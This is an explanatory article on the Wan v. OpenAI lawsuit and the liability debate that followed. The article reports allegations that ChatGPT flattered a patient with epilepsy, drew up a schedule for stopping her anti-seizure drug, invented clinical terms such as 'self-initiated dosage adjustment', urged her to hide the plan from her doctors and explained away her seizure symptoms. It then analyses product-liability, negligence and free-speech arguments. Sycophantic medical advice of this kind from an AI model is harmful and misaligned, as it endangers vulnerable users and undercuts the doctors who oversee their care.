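# Who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice: the debate after the Bowen Wan lawsuit

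## Bowen Wan's death, the lawsuit and the questions commentators asked

*Wan v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, filed it in San Francisco County Superior Court on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, planned their daughter's withdrawal from her anti-seizure medicine, told her to hide the plan from her doctors and kept reassuring her as her symptoms worsened. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit became public, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

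A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program that replies to whatever a user types and can carry on a conversation for hours. People ask ChatGPT about their health, and its answers can be as specific as a doctor's, but it has no medical licence and no doctor reads its answers before the user does. Courts have long experience with doctors who give bad advice and with manufacturers whose products injure people, but a program that gives one person detailed medical advice does not fit neatly into either group. The debate after the lawsuit is about whether the company that made the program, the adult who acted on its advice, or both in some proportion should be held responsible for the harm when such advice is dangerous, and whether government should set rules in advance.

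Wan was using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that critics had faulted for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and approve their views or plans even when they are wrong. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. Her death cannot have prompted the removal, because nobody found her body until the 14th.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from a New York Times investigation by Teddy Rosenbluth, which The Straits Times (2026) reprinted as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*. The New York Times obtained Wan's complete chat history, from February 2023 until her death, reviewed more than 270,000 messages, and interviewed doctors, including the specialist who treated her. One of the fullest retellings is *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (roughly, "270,000 messages and the final plan to stop the medicine"),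 published in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the news site ifeng. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so English quotations from the chats are translations. Her parents' complaint adds further dates and details, which remain allegations.

### Illness, isolation and an earlier change of medicine

Wan was diagnosed with epilepsy at 14, according to Colliander (2026) in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* ("Parents sue OpenAI"), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid. Medication controlled the epilepsy for years, but around 2021 it began to lose its effect, and she started having seizures almost every day, sometimes several a day. Other medicines did not stop them. She went on disability leave from Amazon, where she worked on machine learning, and her doctors discussed whether brain surgery might be suitable.

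Wan spent most of her time at home because she was afraid of having a seizure in public, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This made it hard for her to form new friendships. Her regular phone calls with her parents, which she had made since leaving their village in China for the United States, were one of her main connections to other people.

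She began using ChatGPT in 2023, at first to ask about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, and some conversations ran for hours into the night. She told the chatbot she thought of it as a friend. During the same period she phoned her parents less often. It is unclear whether the chatbot drew her away from her family, because her illness had already confined her to her home before ChatGPT existed, and the chat history cannot show how often she would have called her parents without it. According to that history, ChatGPT was the adviser she consulted most by the time she asked about stopping a medicine.

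The first medicine she asked ChatGPT about was an antidepressant. She worried that the drug dulled her thinking and would stop her returning to software development. ChatGPT compared drugs and doses at her request and helped her write to her doctor to ask for a change. The doctor, Nicholas Poolos, was one of the heads of the regional epilepsy centre at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system. He agreed to adjust the prescription but thought the dose she wanted was too low to work.

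Up to this point, the chatbot had helped a patient put a request to her doctor, which is fairly ordinary. Poolos had considered the request and given a medical reason for refusing part of it. Wan then pasted his answer into the chat. According to 凤凰网科技, ChatGPT suggested that she let Poolos prescribe as he saw fit and then decide for herself how low to start. She asked whether they could cut up the pills without telling him, and the reply began "yes, you can absolutely do that." It then called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit, especially for patients as cognitively sensitive as Wan.

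Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of the term and would not advise a patient to do this. The reply was therefore sycophantic, since it approved a plan that Wan had proposed, and also factually wrong about what doctors do, in language that sounded like clinical knowledge. A patient might discount flattery from a friendly program, but she would find it much harder to recognize that a plausible technical phrase had no basis in medical practice, particularly when the only person who could have corrected it was the doctor she had decided not to tell.

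### The plan to stop lamotrigine

Lamotrigine, the anti-seizure medicine at the centre of the lawsuit, was partly working. Her doctors had gradually raised the dose over about a year, and her seizures had fallen from daily to a few a month.

In November 2025, on her 31st birthday, Wan learned that Amazon was eliminating her job. She was still on medical leave and was waiting for a company lawyer to provide material for her application for permanent residence in the United States. To stay in the country, she needed new work by mid-February 2026, which meant technical tests and interviews in English. She was already worried about the side effects of lamotrigine, which she believed slowed her thinking and speech, and the layoff made that worry more urgent.

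In January 2026 Bowen Wan told ChatGPT that she wanted to take less lamotrigine so that she would speak more fluently in interviews. ChatGPT endorsed her idea, supplied a schedule for tapering (reducing a medicine's dose in steps) and predicted how her speech would improve. As she kept asking, it produced new schedules, which ended with no medicine. Her parents date the start of the plan to 16 January.

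Early in a conversation that lasted several hours, ChatGPT recommended that she consult a doctor. As the hours passed, it began instead to praise her decision to adjust the medicine herself. When she said that she distrusted doctors, it answered that their advice often reflects a wish to avoid risk and may not fully consider what is best for her. This change matters for judging the product because a tester who asked GPT-4o a single question about stopping an epilepsy drug might well have received a cautious answer and recorded a pass.

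The US Food and Drug Administration's label for lamotrigine warns that stopping the drug abruptly may make seizures more frequent in people with epilepsy, which is one reason why only a doctor who knows the patient should plan a withdrawal. Poolos told The New York Times that, given Wan's history, he would never have considered taking her off the drug at all. He said that it was clearly helping her and that taking her off it would have been malpractice on his part.

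He had no chance to tell her so, because Wan kept the plan secret. Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a medical appointment on 29 January. The doctor there wanted a blood test that would have shown how much lamotrigine she was taking. She declined, and according to the complaint ChatGPT praised her for it. In the chat history, ChatGPT also approved of her decision to hide the withdrawal from her primary care doctor. Based on the public chronology, the blood test was probably the best opportunity for a clinician to discover what was happening, about two weeks before she died.

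Within days of starting the taper, she was describing new symptoms. She had trouble understanding what she read, and there were gaps in her awareness. Once, she was sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself lying in bed, with no idea what had happened in between. Some of her earlier seizures had been like this.

ChatGPT offered a harmless explanation each time. It attributed the reading trouble to her brain switching from being controlled by the drug to controlling itself, and described the lapse of awareness as a "low-power mode" before sleep. It interpreted a further odd sensation, which may also have been related to a seizure, as a sign that she was starting to reflect on time, death and identity now that the medicine was gone. People with epilepsy learn to treat a gap in memory as a warning. Besides comforting her, ChatGPT's explanations presented such warnings as evidence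 that the plan was succeeding.

The New York Times counted at least 158 times that Wan expressed worry about reducing the medicine, or about six a day if all of them fell between 16 January and her last message. ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional or to trust her doctor. In many of the exchanges about dangerous symptoms it gave no such advice, and it repeatedly told her not to worry. Colliander reports that at one point it assured her she had absolutely no reason for concern.

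The figure of 158 is the newspaper's own count, and it depends on what its reporters classed as a worry. Even a much lower number would still suggest that Wan had not made up her mind. Lawyers on either side could use the figure. It suggests that she was open to being talked out of the plan, so a firm warning might have changed the outcome, but also that she understood there was a danger and went on each time.

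In early February, Wan's phone call with her father had become heated when the line suddenly went silent. By the last days of her life, she had stopped taking lamotrigine altogether. She asked ChatGPT whether she should go back on it and proceed more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay off the drug the next day as well, writing that even if her speech was slow and her sleep was poor, "you must persevere." In her final message, sent after 11 p.m. on 11 February, she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that it was not dangerous.

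According to the complaint, she died on or about 12 February, and her body was found in her apartment on 14 February. The King County medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), and a blood test showed lamotrigine at a level far below the therapeutic range. Her parents found the conversations on her phone while settling her affairs.

### The lawsuit

The parents are suing OpenAI, three related companies and, personally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Schenk Law Firm represents them. The case has joined a group of coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, where a single judge handles the Californian suits against the company. Seven families had sued earlier over GPT-4o. Some other plaintiffs also blame medical advice. They include Sam Nelson's parents, whose lawyers describe his death in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT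 Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, and the man in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

The complaint makes eight claims. The claims reporters have described include negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine and of psychology, product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death. They rest on the same events but require the parents to prove different things.

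Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where the law required it. A plaintiff must first show that the defendant had this legal obligation, called a duty of care. The plaintiff must then show that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court judges conduct. A motorist, for example, must drive as a reasonable driver would, and a doctor must treat patients as a competent doctor would. Finally, the plaintiff must show that the lapse caused the injury, because carelessness that made no difference to what happened does not lead to damages.

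Much of the parents' case depends on which standard the court applies. If the court compares OpenAI with a reasonable software company, the parties will argue about what such a company does to make its product safe for people who ask about medicines. If the court compares ChatGPT's conduct with a doctor's, the parents can cite Poolos's statement that the same act would have been malpractice. This is probably why the family emphasises the unlicensed practice of medicine, which means diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a person without a medical licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the accusation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed the tapering schedule. Benjamin Schenk, the family's lawyer, argues that the program diagnosed Wan, wrote out a plan dose by dose and revised it when she had seizures.

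Strict product liability, by contrast, makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The buyer of a ladder that collapses, for example, has to show only that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design rather than in how one unit was made. Every copy has it, so a finding against the company in one case can have consequences for many others. In ChatGPT's case, the argument would be that a program which approves and then plans a patient's withdrawal from a necessary drug is unsafe as designed, however much OpenAI tested it. The company may reply that a conversation is not a product, and EconoTimes presents the suit as a case of product-liability claims against an AI service.

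Under failure to warn, a maker is liable for not telling users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The claim can apply even if a product cannot be made entirely safe, and it depends on whether users received enough information to protect themselves. A wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and compensates them for their own loss. It must rest on an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product.

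The parents also say that ChatGPT presented dangerous withdrawal symptoms as good results and treated Wan's doctors as obstacles for her to manage. They accuse OpenAI of putting engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards. They cite the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which in their reading protects copyrighted text more firmly than it restricts medical advice. They further allege that the chatbot may have been less likely to refuse Wan because she wrote in Chinese. Testers could check this by asking the model the same questions in Chinese and English, if OpenAI can still run GPT-4o and the court gives them access to it.

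The parents are seeking compensatory damages for their loss, punitive damages, and a court order changing ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone would not be enough. The accusation about growth and engagement is likely to matter most here because it concerns what the company's leaders knew and chose. The court order would affect people who have no connection with the Wan family, and a judge would have to decide in some detail how a chatbot should answer questions about medicines.

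### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He said newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps. The company continues to evaluate harmful answers and works with clinicians to test its models. Pusateri added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, though OpenAI believes AI can help people understand health information, deal with insurance and complicated health systems, and prepare for appointments.

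In his reported remarks, Pusateri did not dispute the content of the messages or say that they caused Wan's death. His statement is mainly about the present, which limits how much it helps the company in this lawsuit. Whether GPT-4o was defective and whether OpenAI took reasonable care are questions about January and February 2026, and later improvements don't settle them. The improvements are more relevant to the parents' request for new safeguards, because OpenAI can argue that it has already made the changes they want. To assess that argument, a court would need evidence of how the current models behave in long conversations with anxious and persistent users, since in Wan's case the cautious advice was there at the beginning and faded later.

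Wan's chat history shows that she used ChatGPT for insurance, disability benefits and writing to her doctor, which are among the good uses Pusateri listed. The dangerous advice came from the same program, often on the same subjects, and sometimes directly after the useful help. By OpenAI's distinction, drafting a message to Poolos is acceptable and explaining how to get round his answer plainly is not. In the antidepressant episode the two were one message apart, so a rule that permits the first and prevents the second has to work within a single conversation.

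### The questions in the commentary

The lawsuit prompted a broader discussion of responsibility in the following week. On 3 November the journalist Indranil Sen opened Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (2026) with Wan's death. Sen says people like chatbots because they are patient, sound sympathetic and explain difficult subjects simply. He then asks what happens if the reassurance is misplaced and the chatbot is merely agreeing with someone about to make a dangerous decision. He also asks who is responsible if that person follows the advice and comes to harm.

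Sen argues that, unlike a search engine, a chatbot responds directly to the individual and keeps track of a long conversation. It can also sound confident when it lacks important information, which makes its answer seem more credible than it is. The comparison fits Wan's case well. A search for her medicine would have returned pages written for patients in general, which she would have had to apply to herself. ChatGPT could use her doctor's reply, her fear of interviews and the morning's symptoms to write an answer about her. Although this personal detail did not make the answers correct, it made them more useful to her and probably more persuasive.

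Sen cites two studies related to sycophancy. In one, published in *Science*, 11 models endorsed users' positions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the other, published in *Nature*, models trained to sound warmer made more errors, including on medical knowledge. Sen writes that neither study proves that sycophancy caused Wan's death, though both suggest that it may be risky for a vulnerable person who needs advice on something serious. That is a fair reading, because research on groups of users can show only that a kind of answer tends to influence people. Whether it influenced Wan and whether the withdrawal then killed her are separate questions that depend on her own messages and on medical evidence.

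The headline of Sen's article is about who is responsible, but the body is about a narrower question, what technology companies owe people who rely on AI for decisions about their health. A company can have obligations without being the only party at fault. Wan was an adult and a machine-learning engineer. She proposed the reduction herself, kept it from her doctors and turned down a blood test. She was also ill, isolated and about to lose her right to stay in the country, and the adviser she trusted most kept telling her that she was doing well. People will hold Wan or the company responsible depending on which of these facts they consider decisive, but the law does not always require a choice. Under comparative fault, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame, a jury can hold a company liable and still find the user partly responsible.

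The San Francisco case concerns whether particular defendants must pay for one death and change one product. It will not settle broader questions of responsibility, such as how regulators should treat health advice from chatbots in general or what a company should do for users who never sue. Harrison Dupré describes the suit as one of a growing number that raise concerns about relying on general-purpose chatbots for guidance on sensitive subjects such as health.

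Colliander points out that OpenAI has argued in a separate case that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law. The company could use the same reasoning here, arguing that only a person can practise medicine and so a program that discusses a prescription is not doing so. The family responds that the legal test should be the act itself. A schedule for withdrawing a drug has the same effect on the patient whoever or whatever wrote it. If a human stranger with no licence and no access to Wan's medical records had sent her those messages, few people would hesitate to call it practising medicine.

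## The view that OpenAI is liable as the maker of a defective product

Those who would treat OpenAI as a manufacturer argue that Wan died because of the way the company built ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could see and remove the danger far more easily than she could. This product defect claim does not depend on whether a program can practise medicine. On this view, her chat history is evidence of how the product behaved.

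### The design choices behind the advice

The argument starts with how OpenAI trained the model. Developers train a chatbot partly on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this can make the chatbot sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", and said it had withdrawn the update. Lawyers for Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, rely on that admission in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint*. They allege that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals as a result.

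OpenAI's admission shows that the company knew its training could produce this fault and was able to reverse at least one change that made it worse. It does not prove that GPT-4o was still defective in January 2026, because OpenAI had withdrawn the update about nine months before Wan began reducing her medicine.

Memory is another disputed feature. Also in April 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o more access to users' earlier conversations. Irwin's lawyers allege that ChatGPT saved notes about his breakup, his depression and his supposed inventions, and drew on them when it praised him. Memory ought to make a chatbot safer for a patient, because a record of epilepsy is a reason to treat a lapse of awareness as a possible seizure. Wan's parents can argue that ChatGPT had the relevant facts and that its design led it to use them to make its reassurance more personal.

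The companion-like tone added to this, since Wan regarded the chatbot as a friend. Another plaintiff, Scott Winters, received similar messages, according to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which alleges that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice in several hundred messages. In one about his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it told him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future". The phrase combines praise with invented clinical language, as "self-initiated dosage adjustment" did in Wan's case. If both accounts are accurate, the behaviour looks like a trait of the model rather than an accident in one conversation. However, lawyers chose these examples because they were bad, so the examples cannot show how often GPT-4o answered this way.

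The remaining complaint concerns what the program does when a conversation turns into a medical emergency. ChatGPT advised Wan early on to see a doctor, but nothing in the product appears to have forced it to repeat that advice when she described gaps in her awareness.

California's reason for holding manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness fits these allegations quite well. The state's Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the head. It reasoned that the cost of such injuries should fall on the companies that put defective products on the market, because the people injured cannot protect themselves. OpenAI can test a model on thousands of simulated patients, look for dangerous patterns across real conversations and change the model for everyone at once. Wan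 could check an answer only by asking a doctor or asking ChatGPT again, and the chatbot had encouraged her not to tell her doctors.

Opinion writers were making a broader case for liability before her parents sued. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argued that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that American courts should hold their makers accountable. Growing harm is a good reason to want a remedy, but it does not show that a particular product is defective. To prove a defect, the family has to satisfy one of two legal tests.

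### California's tests for a design defect

Both tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a man was injured while operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect based on what consumers expect or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o, invoke both tests in their lawsuit, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of the case by the law firm McGuireWoods.

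Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The family would first argue that asking ChatGPT about a prescription is a foreseeable use. OpenAI would struggle to dispute this because its spokesman listed understanding health information among the things ChatGPT can help with.

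The family would then have to identify which expectation ChatGPT failed to meet. An expectation that it never makes a medical mistake would be too broad, because most users know that it makes mistakes. The parents would do better to argue that users expect a program that has been given a patient's diagnosis not to present possible seizures as progress and urge her to continue. On the alleged facts, ChatGPT did both. The parents would still have to prove that this failure caused their daughter's death.

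The expectation is objective, so it does not depend on what Wan knew about machine learning. Her expertise is more relevant to comparative fault.

OpenAI's best reply is that the consumer expectations test does not suit ChatGPT. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court confined the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that the public has no settled idea of how a language model should handle an hours-long medical conversation. A judge may well agree if the dispute is about training methods. If the family limits the dispute to ChatGPT's answers about Wan's symptoms, jurors can probably decide without an expert.

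The risk-benefit test allows more technical evidence. If the family shows that the design was a cause of Wan's death, OpenAI must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which is an unusual burden for a defendant. A jury may use hindsight and can find a defect even if the company's engineers behaved reasonably. The court in *Barker* listed five factors for weighing risks against benefits, which might apply to this case as follows.

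| Factor | What the family can argue | What OpenAI can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | Stopping a necessary epilepsy drug can lead to death | Most health questions carry no comparable danger |
| Likelihood of harm | Worried patients ask repeatedly, and the warnings to Wan faded | Known deaths are few beside the number of people who use ChatGPT |
| Feasibility of a safer design | OpenAI enforced firm rules on other subjects and already had newer models | No known design prevents every dangerous answer |
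| Cost of a safer design | The company had already paid to develop the newer models | Thorough clinical testing in many languages is expensive |
| Disadvantages of a safer design | A rule for dangerous symptoms would leave ordinary health questions alone | A more cautious model would withhold useful answers, including from people who cannot see a doctor |

Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty in suits over language models. An engineer can show a jury the same saw with and without a guard, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values, and a change that improves one kind of answer may worsen another. The difficulty matters less in California because OpenAI bears the burden of proof on risks and benefits. In practice,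 though, a jury will want to know what the company should have done instead, and the family has several possible answers.

One alternative is a firm rule on medical advice, like OpenAI's rule on copyrighted text. Colliander reports the family's claim that the restriction on medical advice was only a default that users could negotiate away. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents drew a similar comparison in their earlier suit over their son's suicide. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make some rules resistant to persuasion, but it is weaker evidence that a medical rule would have been easy to write. A program can compare its output with an existing book, but no such text marks the point at which explaining a drug becomes advising someone to stop taking it.

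A narrower alternative would restrict ChatGPT only when a user reported danger signs. If a user with epilepsy reported a lapse of awareness while cutting down a medicine, ChatGPT would stop discussing the schedule, tell her to contact a doctor urgently and repeat that answer however often she asked. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblin family proposes comparable measures for suicidal users, including ending the conversation and stronger escalation to outside help. This design seems the most promising for Wan's parents because it addresses the alleged failure directly and takes little away from other users. It would still produce false alarms, and its success would depend on how reliably the model recognised a seizure from an informal description, such as Wan's account of finding herself in bed.

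OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as less sycophantic. The family can therefore argue that a safer design was already on sale five months before Wan began to reduce her medicine. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. The company can answer that customers' wish to keep GPT-4o is evidence of its benefits. A jury's view of that answer may depend on why customers wanted the model back. If they valued the same warmth and agreement that encouraged Wan to continue, then the feature that benefited them also created the risk.

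To find out whether GPT-5 would have answered Wan better, experts would have to run her original conversations through both models many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on each run. If GPT-5 consistently did better, that would be strong evidence of a feasible alternative. If both models became more reassuring as the conversations went on, OpenAI could argue that nobody in the industry yet knew how to solve the problem. The jury could still find that the risks of offering the product in that form outweighed the benefits.

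### How negligent design differs

Unlike strict liability, a negligent design claim concerns the maker's conduct rather than the condition of the product. Wan's parents would have to prove what OpenAI knew or should have known by early 2026 and what a reasonable developer would have done about it, and the burden of proof would stay with them throughout. A jury could therefore find that GPT-4o had a design defect but that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

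Internal evidence therefore matters more to a negligence claim. In Irwin's case, Tech Justice Law alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market in 2024 and bypassed safety procedures. Test results, staff warnings and records of earlier complaints could support or undermine that allegation. Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI accumulated detailed information about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them. Wan's parents could make the same argument about the symptoms she reported.

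It is unclear whether information a user gives to ChatGPT counts as something OpenAI knows. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Wan stated her illness, medicine and symptoms openly, which makes the danger easier to foresee than another person's secret crime. But there is no public evidence that any employee read her messages. Her parents would do better to argue that OpenAI should have expected patients in general to ask such questions and built a system to detect the dangerous ones.

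The two claims also differ in how the family can use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. California's rules of evidence prevent a plaintiff from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a strict-liability case. OpenAI's statement that its current models handle urgent situations better could therefore help the parents show, in their strict-liability claim, that a safer design was possible.

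### Whether advice can be a product

All of this assumes that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a software-based service, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026), and if the courts agree, strict product liability does not apply. A related objection is harder for the family to answer. Wan was harmed by acting on advice she read, not by a physical fault in her phone, and American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products.

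The leading example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and relied on its descriptions to decide which of the mushrooms they gathered were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their claims.

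The court distinguished the book as a physical object from the information in it. Product liability could have applied if the binding had injured a reader. But that law had developed for tangible things, and the judges declined to extend it to ideas because they feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they knew. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of its books.

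The plaintiffs' one promising comparison was with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products when errors in them contributed to plane crashes. The Ninth Circuit explained that a chart is a technical tool that a pilot uses much like a compass. The mushroom guide was closer to a book about how to use a compass, which the judges called "pure thought and expression". They added that software that failed to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

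*Winter* is a serious obstacle for Wan's parents because it also involved people harmed by trusting health-related information. If Wan had found the same schedule in a badly written book, a strict-liability claim against the publisher would almost certainly fail. The parents can still distinguish the case. Putnam passed on another company's text, while OpenAI built and operated the system that wrote the answers. Readers of a guide also have to decide whether a general description fits the mushroom in front of them. ChatGPT produced a plan based on Wan's own circumstances and revised it when she reported trouble, so in that respect she used it more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

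These differences count most against applying the negligence part of *Winter*, which depended on the publisher's limited role. They do less to answer the court's concern about ideas, because a personal letter is more specific than a book but still consists of words. The parents therefore need to show that something other than the content of the advice was defective.

Megan Garcia succeeded with an argument of this kind, at least at an early stage. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after forming an attachment to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional personalities. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. It argued that product law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George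 Mason University.

Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but she allowed the product claims to proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages. Conway reasoned that although the conversations may have harmed the boy, the alleged defects had made them possible.

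That reasoning would help Wan's parents if a California judge adopted it. They could argue that training for approval, poor escalation and the loss of caution over a long conversation were defects in the program that caused the dangerous messages. This strategy is already common. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), another law firm's review, describes how plaintiffs recast complaints about bad outputs as complaints about a system's architecture.

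One objection to stretching it this far is that almost any harmful statement has some process behind it. The mushroom readers could have complained that their publisher's process for producing books included no fact-checking, and if that were enough, *Winter* would bar few claims. Sycophancy is also harder to separate from content than age verification is, because a court would have to examine what ChatGPT said to decide whether it was too agreeable. It could decide whether an app should admit a 14-year-old without reading any messages.

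The family's product claim is therefore strongest where it concerns the chatbot's behaviour across the conversation. Caution that disappears under repeated questioning is a fault in how the system performs, and engineers can measure it across many subjects and users. Failing to respond to danger signs is also a fault in performance. The claim is weakest where it treats the tapering schedule itself as the defect, because a schedule is the kind of information that *Winter* excluded, though it may be the parents' most persuasive evidence.

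### What the rulings bind

Neither case controls the result in San Francisco, because a trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may follow it if they find it convincing. *Garcia* was a federal trial court ruling in Florida on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Conway refused in July 2025 to send the question to an appeals court early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

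*Winter* carries more authority because an appeals court decided it, and it remains important in federal courts in the western states. But California courts do not have to follow a federal court's view of California law, so only the state's appellate courts can settle the matter for the judge handling the cases against OpenAI.

That judge does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for the cases to be coordinated in Social Media Victims Law Center's *In re* (2025). The resulting order of 3 February 2026 brought twelve cases together and paused further challenges to the complaints. Companies usually argue in such challenges that their service is not a product.

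In April 2026, a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI* proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The suit alleges that a man became violent after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court, and that he refused. Hagens Berman, a law firm that publishes updates on the case, quotes him as saying that federal courts frequently deal with product liability questions about new technology, but he was explaining which court could hear the dispute.

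Courts in Florida may answer this question sooner than courts in California. OpenAI's motion in the university shooting case was before a federal court in Florida in September 2026. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer who has written on chatbots and free expression, also describes a suit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and Altman, the first by a state. Rulings in these cases could persuade a California judge but would not be binding.

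The litigation over social media suggests another route for Wan's parents. In 2023 the judge overseeing the coordinated California cases against social media companies rejected strict product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. In similar suits, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

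SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* cites that verdict to argue that California should now recognise such features as products, just as its courts modernised consumer protection a century ago. The verdict may also show that plaintiffs can win without that change, since negligence law covers services as well as products. If the San Francisco judge accepts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service, the parents could lose their strict-liability claim and still go to trial over the same design choices. But they would have to prove negligence, and could not rely on the burden of proof that *Barker* places on manufacturers.

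### The First Amendment defence

OpenAI may also argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish speech, and courts are part of government, so the restriction can apply to damages in a private lawsuit. It could defeat negligence claims as well as product claims. (Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, is a separate defence.)

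Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier, unsuccessful suits that blamed music, films, television and video games for injuries. It also relied on the public's right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in these cases, puts the result more strongly in its summary, writing that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

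The point about intention comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a US Supreme Court case about social media. She doubted whether a platform expresses anything when an AI system decides what to remove and no person has made the relevant judgement. Her argument creates a problem for both sides in Wan's case. Wan's parents say that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be agreeable. The more human choice they prove, the more easily OpenAI can call the answers its own expression. But if OpenAI does so, it will find it harder to argue that the answers were unpredictable.

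Free-speech advocates object to leaving chatbot output unprotected. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an early appeal in the *Garcia* case in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that without protection a government could dictate what chatbots may output about gender or marriage. She compared using a chatbot to playing a video game, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told the same outlet that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart.

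The warning about political censorship is a good reason not to declare that chatbot output never counts as speech, but it does not follow that OpenAI should escape liability for Wan's death. The law in *Brown* banned the sale of violent games to children, whereas Wan's parents seek compensation for one death that followed advice to one patient. Doctors also give advice in words, and patients can recover damages when that advice is negligent.

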